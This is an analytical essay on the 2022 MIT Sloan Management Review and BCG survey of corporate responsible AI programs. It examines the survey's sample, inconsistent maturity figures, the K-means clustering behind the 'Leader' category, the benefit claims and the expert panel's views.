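# The 2022 MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG survey of corporate responsible AI programs

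## The report, its survey and what executives said about their programs

Responsible AI (RAI) is a common name for the rules, roles and practices that organizations use to try to keep their artificial intelligence systems from harming people. In September 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review (MIT SMR), the management journal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), a report on large companies' progress with RAI. It drew on a global survey of executives, a handful of interviews and the opinions of an expert panel. Most executives surveyed thought RAI belonged on top management's agenda, but far fewer said their own organization had a developed program.

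Companies were using AI widely by the time BCG announced the report on 20 September 2022. BCG noted in the announcement that 90% of companies in a 2019 MIT SMR and BCG survey had invested in the technology. Lawmakers were also drafting the first laws specific to AI, such as the European Union's proposed AI Act and rules in New York and California on the use of AI in employment.

### Authors, sponsor and definition

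Elizabeth Renieris was a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a guest editor at MIT SMR, and she ran a law and policy consultancy. David Kiron was MIT SMR's editorial director for research. Steven Mills was a managing director and partner at BCG and its chief AI ethics officer. According to the biographies Renieris and colleagues supplied, his job was to develop BCG's internal RAI program and guide clients in designing their own.

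BCG also paid for at least part of the work. MIT SMR's Middle East edition has a version of the report with the same title, under the name of Sayed (2022). It includes a sponsorship statement that the authors directed the research and analysis and that BCG was both collaborator and sponsor. Five of the report's sixteen credited contributors also signed BCG's own article about the results. So a firm that advises companies on RAI programs helped to design, fund and write a study whose message is that most companies need better ones. This is a reason to look closely at how BCG words the answers, since its wording varies from page to page, but it does not make the answers wrong.

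MIT SMR and BCG define RAI as a framework of principles, policies, tools and processes to ensure that AI systems work "in the service of good for individuals and society" and still transform the business. The survey used the same definition, according to the method note in eMarketer's *Factors Hampering Responsible AI Initiatives at Their Company According to Executives Worldwide* (2022), a chart the market research firm made from the survey data. The definition is demanding because it requires both a social good and a commercial result, but it does not settle how many policies or processes an organization needs before it has a program. Stackpole, in *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'*, a summary for MIT's business school, reports that 36% of respondents saw confusion over the term as a hurdle. Respondents probably had different things in mind when they answered.

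### The sample

MIT SMR and BCG ran the survey in spring 2022 and analyzed 1,093 responses. Every respondent represented an organization with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The organizations came from 22 industries and 96 countries, with an average of about 11 respondents per country. The researchers ran a separate survey in Africa, which produced 100 of the responses, and a localized version in China, which produced 99. Together they make up 18% of the sample. The publishers call the respondents "executives" in some places and "managers" in others, so their seniority is unclear.

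The report also draws on interviews with four executives: Kathy Baxter of Salesforce, Linda Leopold of H&M Group, Katia Walsh of Levi Strauss and Brian Yutko of Boeing. Leopold, Walsh and Yutko also sat on the expert panel, so the interviews and the panel are not fully separate sources of opinion.

MIT SMR and BCG do not explain on the web pages available without registration how they recruited respondents, how many people they invited or what share replied. The longer method note that MIT SMR published with the 2023 edition also omits these details. Without them, readers cannot tell whether people already interested in RAI were more likely to answer. If they were, the survey overstates both the support for RAI and the number of programs. The percentages describe the respondents, and it would be unwise to treat them as estimates for all large companies.

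The sample size also changed during 2022. *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI*, an April article in MIT Sloan Management Review based on the same survey, gives a base of 1,202 respondents. *Should Organizations Link Responsible AI and Corporate Social Responsibility?*, which the magazine published in May, uses the same base. In the April article, 82% of respondents agreed that RAI should be on the top management agenda and 55% that it already was. In September, the figures were 84% and 56%, with a base of 1,093.

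The publishers do not explain the missing 109 responses. Both counts include the African and Chinese data, and the April percentages already refer to companies above the $100 million threshold, so neither the regional data nor the threshold obviously explains the difference. The researchers may have removed incomplete or unreliable answers over the summer. If the 1,093 are a subset of the 1,202, roughly six in ten of the people removed had agreed that RAI should be a top management matter, and removing them slightly raised the share who agreed. The change is too small to affect the main finding.

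### Priority and practice

For the April article, MIT Sloan Management Review defined the top management agenda as a short list of named strategic priorities or a regular item at leadership meetings. The report builds its argument on the gap between the 84% of respondents who wanted RAI on that agenda and the 56% who said it was there. The first number is weaker evidence because an executive can easily agree that something called "responsible" deserves attention, whereas the second question at least concerns what the organization does.

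About half of respondents (52%) said their organization had an RAI program, in BCG's wording. Stackpole describes the same 52% as firms with "some level" of RAI practices, which is a less demanding description because a company can run a few checks on its models without having a program. More respondents said RAI was on the top management agenda than reported a program, so at least 4% of respondents reported management attention to RAI but no program.

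Among respondents with a program, 79% said its implementation was limited in scale and scope. Scale here means how widely the organization deploys its RAI efforts, from ad hoc use to the whole enterprise. Scope means which elements the program contains, such as policies or governance, and which concerns it covers, such as fairness or safety. Twenty-five percent of respondents reported a fully mature program.

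In BCG's *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, Mills, Singer and colleagues report that 42% of respondents called AI a top strategic priority, but only 19% of this group had a fully implemented RAI program. They think the program should come first, because a company that uses more AI, and more complex AI, has more that can go wrong.

Respondents most often said their RAI work was held back by a lack of expertise and talent (54%) and a lack of training or knowledge among staff (53%). They also cited limited attention from senior leaders (43%), limited funding (43%) and limited awareness of RAI initiatives (42%). Respondents could evidently choose several answers. The leadership figure fits the rest of the survey, in which 44% did not say that RAI was on the top management agenda. However, these are executives' opinions about causes, and a shortage of experts is easier to report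 than a lack of interest. It is also the obstacle that a consultancy such as BCG is best placed to remove.

### How many programs were fully mature

The figures on mature programs are hard to reconcile. The table shows each one as a share of the whole sample, calculated using the base the publishers describe.

| Published figure | Base | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 52% have an RAI program | All respondents | 52% |
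| 79% of programs are limited in scale and scope | Respondents with a program | 41% |
| The other 21% of programs | Respondents with a program | 11% |
| 25% have a fully mature program | All respondents | 25% |
| 19% have a fully implemented program | The 42% for whom AI is a top strategic priority | 8% |

If 21% of the 52% with a program did not call it limited, they make up about 11% of the sample, or some 119 people. Yet 25% of the sample, some 273 people, reported a fully mature program. Both results can hold only if at least 14% of respondents called their program fully mature and either also called it limited in scale and scope or said elsewhere that they had none.

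The 19% figure is more consistent with a total of 11% than with one of 25%. Companies that put AI first and had a fully implemented program make up 8% of the sample. If the total were 25%, the other 17 points would have to come from the 58% of respondents whose companies did not put AI first, so 29% of that group would have a fully implemented program. Companies less interested in AI would then have been much better at governing it, which is hard to believe. If the total were 11%, the rate in that group would be about 5%.

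Part of the trouble is probably wording. BCG writes in its announcement that 25% have "comprehensive" programs, and later that less than one-quarter have a "fully implemented" one. Stackpole uses "fully mature" for the 25%. Mills and colleagues put fully mature programs at 16%, the share of organizations that the researchers classed as Leaders by a statistical method rather than by asking respondents for a rating. These terms do not mean the same thing. A bank might consider its program for lending models fully mature but acknowledge that it covers none of the bank's other uses of AI.

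Another possible reason is that the questions were put to different groups of respondents. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *RAI Enables the Kind of Innovation That Matters*, also from 2022, the result on improved products and services is based on 619 responses. That is 51% of 1,202, very close to the share with a program, which suggests that the researchers put some questions only to organizations that had one. Similarly, in the 2023 questionnaire, they asked about implementation only in relation to the policies and processes a respondent had just ticked. If the 25% was a share of respondents with a program, it would be 13% of the sample, and most of the conflict would disappear. But both BCG and Stackpole present it as a share of all respondents, and neither publisher gives the exact question on its public pages.

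Some respondents may have answered loosely. The survey asked to what extent an organization's RAI initiatives were connected to its corporate social responsibility efforts, and 90% reported at least a minor connection. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the base for that figure as all 1,202 respondents. Only about half of them had an RAI program, so nearly 40% of respondents reported a connection for initiatives that didn't amount to a program. They may have counted scattered efforts or picked an answer that sounded reasonable.

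Based on the published data, between a tenth and a quarter of respondents regarded their program as complete. BCG's announcement gave 25%, the top of that range, but the lower end fits respondents' other answers better.

### Africa and China

BCG published separate results for Africa and China, which each had their own fieldwork. In Africa, 74% of respondents said that RAI was on their top management agenda, and 69% said that their organization was prepared for emerging AI requirements and regulations. In China, both figures were 63%. The overall 56% includes both groups. If the researchers did not weight the answers, the share for the rest of the world would be about 53%.

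Chinese respondents reported longer experience with responsible AI. Of these, 39% said their organization's efforts had been under way for one to three years, and 20% said more than five years. In Africa, 55% of respondents said a year or less, including 10% who said less than six months.

With about 100 people in each group, the comparison is weak. Even if both were random samples, a difference of less than 13 points could easily come from chance, and the gap on the management agenda is 11. Oddly, 69% of the African respondents felt prepared for regulation, although more than half had efforts no older than a year. Across the whole survey, according to Stackpole, only 51% of the Leaders, the most mature organizations in the sample, felt ready for new rules. African companies may face fewer such rules or expect milder ones, or the question may have measured confidence more than preparation.

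### One executive's view of a whole company

This problem affects the whole survey, because each respondent rated an entire organization. An executive in a company with thousands of employees may know the policy but not whether the teams that build AI systems follow it. The person who runs the RAI program has a reason to rate it highly. Someone who has never seen a thorough program may think a modest one is complete.

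BCG had found evidence of this a year earlier. In a survey of senior executives at 1,034 large organizations, BCG (2021) reported that 55% overestimated the maturity of their RAI program. Mills, who also coauthored that study, called many organizations "overly optimistic".

The method was to compare two kinds of answer from the same person. Respondents first chose one of four descriptions of their organization's overall progress: 2% said that it had made none, 11% that it had defined principles, 52% that it had partially implemented RAI and 35% that it had fully implemented it. They then answered 21 more specific questions about implementation in seven areas:

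- how the organization governs its data and protects privacy
- whether its AI systems treat people fairly
- whether the systems are safe, secure and robust
- whether people can see and explain how the systems reach their results
- who answers for the systems
- how the organization limits harm to society and the environment
- "human plus AI", meaning that systems should empower people and leave them in authority

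BCG used the 21 answers to sort the organizations into four stages: lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%). An organization had overestimated itself if its overall answer placed it higher than its stage. Of the 35% of organizations that claimed full implementation, 54% had overestimated themselves. About 16% of the sample therefore claimed full implementation and gave detailed answers that matched.

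No outsider inspected any of these companies. BCG compared each person's general impression of their company's program with the same person's answers about specific areas. If those specific answers were also too favorable, the real overestimation was larger than BCG measured. It could also have been smaller, because BCG chose the seven areas. A company that never meant its program to cover environmental impact, for example, would be rated lower because it disagreed with BCG about what RAI includes.

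Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust a single overall rating. If executives in 2022 overestimated full maturity at the same rate, the 25% would fall to between 11% and 12%. This probably matches the 11% calculated above only by coincidence, since the two surveys sampled different populations. The 2021 survey covered only organizations that were already applying AI and had at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. Its respondents also had to be directly involved in developing, using or managing an AI system. MIT SMR and BCG mention no such requirement for 2022, so some of that year's respondents may have had little to do with their company's AI.

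## How the Leader category was built and how Leaders differed from the rest

Renieris, Kiron and Mills used a second measure of maturity that did not ask respondents to rate their program overall. They used K-means clustering to group organizations with similar answers, and named the most mature group RAI Leaders. Leaders made up 16% of respondents, or about 175 people. Most of the report's findings about good RAI programs come from comparing Leaders with the other 84%, the Non-Leaders.

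### How K-means sorts organizations

K-means sorts numerical data into K groups, where K is a number the analyst chooses in advance. According to *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (2024), the algorithm starts with K randomly chosen points as the centers of the groups. It assigns each case to the nearest center, then moves each center to the average of the cases assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until no case changes group.

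The table shows six invented organizations, scored from 0 to 10 on the scale and scope of their RAI programs. The analyst asks for three groups, and the computer happens to start from A, C and D.

| Organization | Scale | Scope | First grouping | Final grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Low | Low |
| B | 2 | 1 | Low | Low |
| C | 4 | 4 | Middle | Middle |
| D | 5 | 5 | Top | Middle |
| E | 8 | 7 | Top | Top |
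| F | 9 | 9 | Top | Top |

B is closest to A, while E and F are closest to D, so D starts in the top group. The average of D, E and F is 7.3 for scale and 7 for scope. D is now 3.1 points from the center of its own group but only 1.4 from C, so it moves to the middle group. After the centers move again, every organization is in the group with the nearest center, so the procedure stops with E and F as the Leaders.

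The aim is to minimize the sum of the squared distances between the organizations and their group centers. In this example, the total falls from 17.2 after the first grouping to 4.0 after the second. K-means does not always find the lowest total. If it had started from D, E and F, it would have stopped with A, B, C and D in one group, E and F each alone, and a total of 22.75. Analysts therefore usually run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

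### Three groups, reported as two

For the 2022 report, Renieris and colleagues used K-means clustering to sort organizations into three groups by the scale and scope of their responsible AI efforts. They called the group that was most mature on both measures Leaders and merged the other two into Non-Leaders, so a company with a solid but partial program counts the same as a company with none. Neither MIT Sloan Management Review nor BCG gives the sizes of the two merged groups on its public pages.

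The report's note on the method does not list the survey questions behind the scores. MIT Sloan Management Review does list them for the 2023 edition, in which the researchers used three:

- what the organization considers part of its RAI program
- how far the organization has implemented and adopted those policies, processes or approaches
- which considerations the respondent personally regards as part of RAI

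The last question is an odd one to use for rating a company. An executive who thinks RAI should include environmental impact can raise the organization's score even if its program ignores the environment. The question also had considerable influence, because the researchers regrouped the answers about the program's contents and the answers about personal views into six options each to give the two equal weight.

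The publishers have not made enough public to confirm whether the 2022 researchers used the same questions as in 2023. The algorithm, the number of groups and the definitions of scale and scope are the same in both years. In both, scope includes the concerns that "the RAI program" covers. But the 2023 researchers used that description even though one of their questions asked about personal views, so the 2022 wording does not rule out a similar question. The 2022 researchers probably used the same method, including the question about personal views, but this is an inference.

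### A rank within the sample

K-means produces a top group from any sample. If all six organizations in the example cut back their programs until every score halved, the algorithm would return the same three groups. E and F would still be on top, although their programs would now be no better than those of C and D before the cuts. A Leader is therefore an organization that ranks high among the survey's respondents, and its program doesn't have to meet any minimum standard.

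Renieris and colleagues write that the algorithm identified "naturally occurring clusters", but K-means cannot establish that clusters occur naturally. In *Are We Wielding this Hammer Correctly?*, Balijepally, Mangalaraj and Iyengar (2011) review 55 uses of cluster analysis in information systems research and warn that the method produces groups even where the data have no natural ones, and offers no statistical test of whether natural groups exist.

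Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) tested this in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*. In one artificial dataset, 2,000 cases varied continuously on six related measures, with no separate groups. K-means split the cases in half the same way on every run. The researchers then applied it to questionnaires on anxiety and related traits from 8,360 university students, and again got a low group and a high group. They concluded that such groups can be a useful summary, but that a stable result does not prove that distinct types exist.

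The Leaders may well be the upper end of a continuous range. A company that applies its RAI policies across the whole enterprise probably has more of them, so scale and scope should rise together. The Leaders could also be a distinct group. When Pinto and colleagues built a dataset with five separate groups, K-means found all five. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups are separated and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for that dataset and 0.26 for the continuous data.

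In 2023, the MIT SMR and BCG researchers checked their choice of three groups by exploring the data and plotting it with UMAP, which turns data with many dimensions into a flat map. Their method note includes neither the map nor a separation score, so readers cannot check the choice themselves.

The size of the top group also depends on the questions and the number of groups. A cluster analysis also produced the four stages in BCG's 2021 survey, the highest of which held 21% of organizations. *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* also gave every organization a maturity score from 0 to 100. Such a score could serve as a fixed standard, but the publishers' web pages on the 2022 survey do not give one.

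### The 16% and the 25%

BCG has nevertheless presented the Leaders as organizations that meet a standard. Mills and colleagues call the 16% "fully mature", and BCG still did so in a 2026 article. BCG's press release uses "comprehensive" both for the 25% and for the Leaders, a different group that it describes as having invested in creating "comprehensive RAI programs".

If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 9% of respondents rated their program fully mature but were not Leaders. That is more than a third of those who gave the top rating.

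Only about 11% of the sample had a program and did not call it limited in scale and scope. Leaders are 16% of the sample, so nearly a third of them or more must have called their own program limited or had no program at all. This is surprising for a group defined by scale and scope, but it makes sense if "Leader" only means being ahead of the other organizations surveyed.

### How Leaders compared with Non-Leaders

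The publishers' figures on management practice and business benefits come from several pages. The results on RAI committees come from *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue*, an article MIT Sloan Management Review published after the report.

| Respondents reporting that | Leaders | Non-Leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAI is on the top management agenda | 74% | 46% | BCG |
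| The organization invests material resources in RAI | 77% | 39% | BCG |
| RAI is not a box-checking exercise | 61% | 44% | BCG |
| There is an RAI committee or board | 28% | 10% | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| The CEO is involved in RAI | 47% | Less than half the Leaders' figure | Stackpole |
| The organization is ready for AI regulation | 51% | Under a third | Stackpole |
| RAI led to better products and services | 50% | 19% | Mills and colleagues |
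| RAI made the brand more distinctive | 48% | 14% | Mills and colleagues |
| RAI sped up innovation | 43% | 17% | Mills and colleagues |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. In a random sample with about 175 Leaders and 918 Non-Leaders, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight points, and the smallest exact gap in the table is 17. The answers also concern matters other than scale and scope. Balijepally and colleagues recommend comparing groups on such additional variables, because groups will always differ on the variables used to form them. The Leader category therefore carries some information, although investing in RAI is almost part of the definition of a mature program.

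The Leaders' results are modest for organizations that BCG calls fully mature. Seventy-two percent reported having no responsible AI committee or board, about half did not feel ready for regulation, and 39% did not reject the idea that responsible AI is a box-checking exercise.

Some of the comparisons are less certain than they appear in the table. In his summary, Stackpole gives the figure of under a third for regulation as describing organizations with "nascent" RAI initiatives, which may mean only the least mature of the three groups. He also gives the 39% on investment as the share of all respondents. If that is right, the share among Non-Leaders was about 32%, and the gap was 45 points rather than 38.

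In BCG's comparison, 74% of Leaders and 46% of Non-Leaders had RAI on the top management agenda. Those figures would put the share for the whole sample at about 50%, but the report gives 56%. For the total to be 56%, the Non-Leader share would have to be about 53%, which would reduce the gap from 28 points to 21. BCG may have left some respondents out of the comparison, but it does not mention doing so.

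The published averages for how many roles take part in RAI work also differ. Stackpole reports 5.8 for Leaders and 3.9 for Non-Leaders, while MIT Sloan Management Review reports 4.6 and 2.9. In both versions, Leaders involve almost two more roles than Non-Leaders. The second pair is lower by about one role in each group, so the researchers may have counted from two different lists, for instance with and without people outside the organization.

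### Who could report a benefit

A larger problem with the comparison of business benefits is that many Non-Leaders had no RAI program, so they could hardly report that one had improved their products. Only 52% of respondents said that their organization had a program. Leaders made up 16% of the sample and Non-Leaders 84%. If every Leader had a program, Non-Leaders with one made up 36% of the sample and Non-Leaders without one made up 48%, which means that about 57% of Non-Leaders had no program.

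A fairer comparison would be between Leaders and only those Non-Leaders that had a program. The publishers do not provide this comparison, but it can be estimated by assuming that the published Non-Leader percentages cover all Non-Leaders and that none without a program reported a benefit.

| Benefit | Leaders | All Non-Leaders | Non-Leaders with a program (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better products and services | 50% | 19% | 44% |
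| More distinctive brand | 48% | 14% | 33% |
| Faster innovation | 43% | 17% | 40% |

On these assumptions, most of the Leaders' advantage in products and innovation disappears. The published gaps in those two areas would mainly show that organizations with a program report more benefits from it than organizations without one, which is true almost by definition.

Either assumption could be wrong. If some respondents without a formal program credited scattered RAI efforts with a benefit, the estimates in the last column are too high. If the researchers asked only organizations with a program about benefits, the published 19% already describes Non-Leaders with programs and needs no correction.

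An earlier MIT Sloan Management Review article on innovation supports the second possibility, because its 619 responses are close to the number of organizations with a program. In that article, 70% of Leaders and just over 40% of all respondents reported better products and services. If the 619 are the organizations with programs, Leaders make up about 31% of them and account for nearly 22 points of the 40%. The remaining points imply that about 27% of Non-Leaders with programs reported better products and services. The same calculation for faster innovation, which 64% of Leaders and nearly 40% of all respondents reported, gives about 28%.

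The gap in better products between Leaders and other organizations with a program could be as small as 6 points or as large as 43. A change of base does not explain the difference between the two versions. If all Leaders have programs, it should change only the Non-Leaders' figure, but the Leaders' figure is 50% in one version and 70% in the other. The researchers may have used a different Leader group in the earlier analysis, or counted weaker answers as a yes.

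Other summaries of the benefits are also hard to reconcile. Stackpole writes that 41% of Leaders had realized "some measurable business benefit", compared with 14% of companies less invested in RAI. But the share of Leaders with any benefit should be at least as high as the 50% for better products alone, so the 41% probably comes from a stricter question. Mills and colleagues conclude that Leaders are twice as likely as Non-Leaders to benefit, but the ratios in their three examples are between 2.5 and 3.4.

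### Whether maturity causes the benefits

Renieris and colleagues write that Leaders "appear to enjoy clear business benefits from RAI". Stackpole goes further, stating that a leadership role in RAI "translates into" such benefits. This is plausible, since a company that tests its systems before releasing them should find faults earlier, and customers may trust its products more. But MIT SMR and BCG surveyed each respondent once, so the results cannot show whether the mature program came before the benefits.

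Business benefits could help a company become a Leader, rather than result from being one. A company whose AI products sell well has more money for an RAI program, more customers asking about it and more to lose from a scandal. Early signs of a benefit may also persuade management to expand a small program until the company qualifies as a Leader.

Company resources could explain both stronger responsible AI programs and better products, since large, profitable firms can afford specialists, committees and training as well as better product development. Even with the $100 million revenue threshold, companies can differ enormously in size. Researchers can partly correct for this statistically. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers' ethical decisions about generative AI, controlled for firm size and industry when relating respondents' responsible AI practices to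 their workplace conditions. MIT SMR and BCG give raw percentages on their web pages and mention no such adjustment.

The age of the programs may matter too. According to Stackpole, the survey found that business benefits take three years on average to begin. If the Leaders started earlier, some Non-Leaders may have equally well-designed programs that are too new to have produced benefits.

Controlling for size or age would not remove the effect of optimistic respondents. The same person described the program and reported its benefits, so someone inclined to think well of the company would give higher answers to both. *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, a review of this problem in human resource management research, notes that the concern typically arises when the same respondents provide data for all the variables. The survey was particularly exposed because it asked about benefits resulting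 from RAI, which left respondents to judge the cause themselves. If the researchers also used a question about the respondent's personal view of RAI in 2022, it would make this worse, since enthusiasts would be more likely to be classed as Leaders.

Better evidence would come from following the same companies before and after they built their programs, and from measuring the results without asking the people in charge. The next edition did not do this, and BCG (2023) notes that it surveyed different individuals each year.

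## What the expert panel said, and whether mature programs reduce AI failures

The survey linked mature responsible AI programs to better results but could not show why, so MIT SMR and BCG turned to a panel of experts for explanations. During 2022, they gave the panel one statement at a time and asked members how strongly they agreed and why.

Renieris and colleagues report that the panel had more than 25 members, but each poll received only 20 to 22 answers, so some members evidently didn't answer every poll. The members worked for companies such as IBM, Boeing and Huawei, universities such as Carnegie Mellon and the National University of Singapore, and policy bodies such as UNICEF.

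The organizers chose the panelists, and several of them ran the kind of program they were judging. Linda Leopold was H&M's head of responsible AI, and Paula Goldman was Salesforce's first chief ethical and humane use officer, according to her profile in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI / Panelist* series. People in such jobs are unlikely to answer that RAI programs do not work. The panel was also so small that one vote changes a result by about five percentage points. For both reasons, the panelists' arguments are more useful than their vote totals.

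| Statement | Answers |
|---|---|
| RAI should be part of the top management agenda | 18 agreed, 3 were neutral |
| Organizations should tie RAI to corporate social responsibility | 11 agreed, 5 were neutral, 5 disagreed |
| RAI constrains AI-related innovation | 19 disagreed, 3 agreed or were neutral |
| Executives usually think of RAI as a technology issue | 8 agreed, 9 were neutral, 3 disagreed |
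| Mature RAI programs minimize AI system failures | 17 agreed, 3 disagreed or were neutral |

### Management, innovation and technology

Most panelists thought RAI belonged on top management's agenda, as did 84% of survey respondents. One reason, Steven Vosloo of UNICEF told MIT Sloan Management Review, is that developers under constant pressure to meet corporate targets need to know that management will support them when they make difficult ethical decisions.

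Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon, was neutral because he wanted evidence that management's attention does more good than harm. He cited Google, where, by his account, management fired a researcher from the ethics team over her paper on the ethical problems of large language models. He also thought an ethics team's independence mattered. His objection applies to the survey as well, because a company can have RAI on its top agenda whether its managers back the ethics team or overrule it.

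Brian Yutko of Boeing, also neutral, wanted oversight to depend on risk. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that senior managers may not need to oversee AI at a company that uses computer vision only to spot debris in aircraft parts, while defense systems may need their frequent attention. If he is right, some of the companies without RAI on their top management agenda did not need it there.

The panelists' views on innovation were closer than their lopsided vote suggests. David Hardoon, chief data and AI officer at UnionBank of the Philippines, agreed that RAI constrains innovation, much as traffic rules limit how fast people can drive. He argued that RAI has to constrain how companies apply AI, or it would be "nothing more than empty words". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore disagreed with the statement, which he likened to saying that a ban on cloning humans constrains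 genetics. Both expected RAI to stop some uses of AI and differed mainly on whether to call that a constraint on innovation.

Oarabile Mudongo, a policy researcher in Johannesburg, thought RAI might constrain innovation that affects how companies earn revenue, a drawback most of the other panelists did not discuss. A company may have to give up a profitable product. This is possible even though the Leaders reported faster innovation, since a company can develop products faster overall and still abandon some.

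Kim gave the best example on the other side. American law requires lenders to give customers reasons for credit decisions, but AI systems rarely provide them unless designed to. Researchers have responded by developing models that produce explanations for their results. Philip Dawson, a policy adviser, pointed to the growing number of firms that sell software for testing and monitoring AI. He considered this probably the greatest evidence that RAI unlocks innovation, but it mainly shows that RAI has created a market for RAI tools.

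Panelists were least sure whether executives see RAI as a technology issue, and several said it depended on the executive. Ashley Casovan, head of the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute, had met executives who thought statistical tests or good data would solve the problem. Casovan had also met heads of RAI who did not oversee their company's AI and wrote requirements too general for its developers to use. Tshilidzi Marwala of the University of Johannesburg disagreed that executives see RAI as a technology issue, saying they tend to see it as a distraction from making profits.

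The survey offers little support for Hardoon's remark that many organizations take a mainly technological approach. MIT Sloan Management Review cites the finding that a technical leader, such as the chief information officer, led the RAI work in 31% of organizations. But most organizations did not report a technical leader in charge, and a job title is weak evidence of how someone thinks about RAI.

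### Responsible AI and corporate social responsibility

The panel split most clearly over linking responsible AI to corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's efforts to account for its effects on society and the environment. Supporters of the link saw the same values in both. Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, eBay's chief AI officer, told MIT Sloan Management Review that preventing bias, being transparent and treating people fairly were already principles of CSR.

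Opponents mostly worried that CSR was too weak a framework for RAI. Chesterman recalled an old concern that CSR would put the marketing department in charge of accountability instead of legal or compliance. He acknowledged that CSR had since become more serious, with proper reporting and targets. But he argued that so much about AI is unknown that acting responsibly may sometimes mean holding back, even when a company meets every target others have set for it.

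Craig Martell, then at Lyft, wanted RAI to be a requirement for every model, just as a safe workplace is a requirement for every employer. He said CSR efforts often have specific aims. Kim gave the example of Enron, which supported charities while deceiving the public. He added that customers can see CSR work but not most of the technical work behind RAI, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation has less reason to do that technical work.

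Casovan agreed with the statement, although the magazine's article makes her sound like an opponent. It quotes her as saying that she doesn't think organizations should tie responsible AI to corporate social responsibility. Her full answer continues "to the exclusion of other practices", such as regulatory compliance and monitoring.

Survey respondents answered very differently from the panel, with 90% reporting at least some connection between their organization's RAI and CSR efforts. That figure does not measure support for connecting the two, because the researchers asked executives what their own organizations did, whereas they asked the panel what organizations should do. An executive could report a connection and still think it was a mistake.

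The 90% also includes people who reported weak connections. Of all respondents, 23% chose the strongest answer, 24% called the connection moderate, 25% reported some connection and 18% reported a minor one. The magazine separately reports that 73% of Leaders and 35% of Non-Leaders agreed that the two were linked. Since Leaders made up 16% of the sample, that is about 41% of all respondents, much closer to the 47% who reported at least a moderate connection than to the 90%.

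The report's title advises companies that want to lead in RAI to focus on being responsible. Mills argued the same in BCG's press release, saying that true leaders in RAI "are, at their core, responsible businesses". The gap between 73% and 35% is the closest the published data come to supporting this. But it measures whether a company connects its RAI and CSR programs, and as Kim's Enron example shows, a company can have an active CSR program and still behave badly. Company size may also explain part of the gap, as it may for the Leaders' business benefits.

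The panel partly supports the title. Hardoon came closest to it when he wrote that the agenda should be "simply responsible", with no separate category for AI. Chesterman and Martell wanted firm obligations for AI whatever the state of a company's CSR, though they did not argue that its general conduct is unimportant. The magazine's advice in May was also more cautious than the September title, because it told companies with weak CSR to reconsider linking CSR and responsible AI.

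### Why panelists expected fewer failures

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, 17 of 20 panelists agreed with the statement in the title, but some made it true by definition. Kim argued that an AI system that fails ethically cannot be called successful. By that definition, any program that makes systems more ethical reduces failures, whatever happens to their accuracy or reliability. Leopold called a program mature only if it covered fairness, security, privacy and several other concerns and the whole organization had adopted it in practice. Such a program should prevent many failures, but few of the surveyed companies would have had one.

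Casovan agreed strongly "in theory" but said the real answer was "It depends", because there was no common standard for what RAI involves. Dawson was neutral. He thought companies had invested in policies and training but lagged in the testing needed to find out how well a model works. A company could therefore have impressive policies and training and still release faulty systems.

Other panelists doubted that a program could do enough even if it worked well. Vosloo noted that a responsibly developed system can still fail because its goals are badly defined or it does not work properly with other systems. Yutko, who was neutral, also expected other factors to determine whether a system succeeded.

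Richard Benjamins of the telecommunications company Telefónica agreed with the statement but pointed out that a company must also act on the problems it finds. He saw no guarantee that it would, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model". For example, an algorithm that steers customers toward products they do not need may increase sales as intended.

### How many companies had a failure

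Renieris and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of respondents said their organization had experienced an AI failure, which they count as anything from a lapse in technical performance to an outcome that put people at risk. In the magazine's article on the failures poll, the figure is 70% of respondents "in our global survey" who acknowledged at least one failure. The article does not include the question or the number of answers, and neither publisher explains the difference on its public pages.

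The sample shrank by 109 responses during 2022, far too few to explain the difference between 70% of the original sample (about 840 people) and a quarter of the final one (about 270).

The 70% may describe a smaller group. If the same 270 people made up 70% of it, the group would contain about 390 respondents, just over a third of the sample. The researchers might, for instance, have left out everyone who did not know whether there had been a failure, which would mean that nearly two-thirds of the executives did not know. Or the magazine may have reversed the figure, and 70% reported no failure. These are guesses, and the lower figure is safer to use because it appears in the report itself and in BCG's publications.

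Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because nearly every AI system makes mistakes, and under the report's broad definition almost any company that uses AI could have answered yes. More than three-quarters of respondents did not, which suggests that many had something more serious in mind or did not know. Mills and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, because companies without RAI programs may not notice their failures.

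### The claim of 30% fewer failures

BCG has given two versions of its best-known figure on failures. Mills and colleagues write that companies that put scaling their RAI program ahead of scaling their AI have nearly 30% fewer failures. But Mills told both VentureBeat and CIO Dive that companies with both mature AI and a leading RAI program reported 30% fewer failures than companies with mature AI alone.

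AI maturity here means how widely a company uses AI. Renieris and colleagues classed an organization's AI use as mature if the respondent reported "AI at scale" in most business areas or a large number of applications in selected areas. They classed it as immature if the respondent reported only prototypes and pilots or "some applications" in use.

The interview version is the fairer test because it compares only companies with mature AI. A company that puts RAI first may have fewer AI systems, and so fewer chances for one to fail. Limiting the comparison to mature companies reduces this problem but does not remove it, since one might run 50 systems and another 5,000, and neither version gives a failure rate per system.

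The interview version also doesn't cover the order in which a company should build its programs. A company with mature AI and a leading RAI program may have started with either one. Stackpole attributes the advice to develop RAI ahead of AI to the experts interviewed, not to the survey. Mills told VentureBeat that RAI takes three years on average to mature fully, so a company that followed this advice could give up earnings by waiting that long to expand its use of AI.

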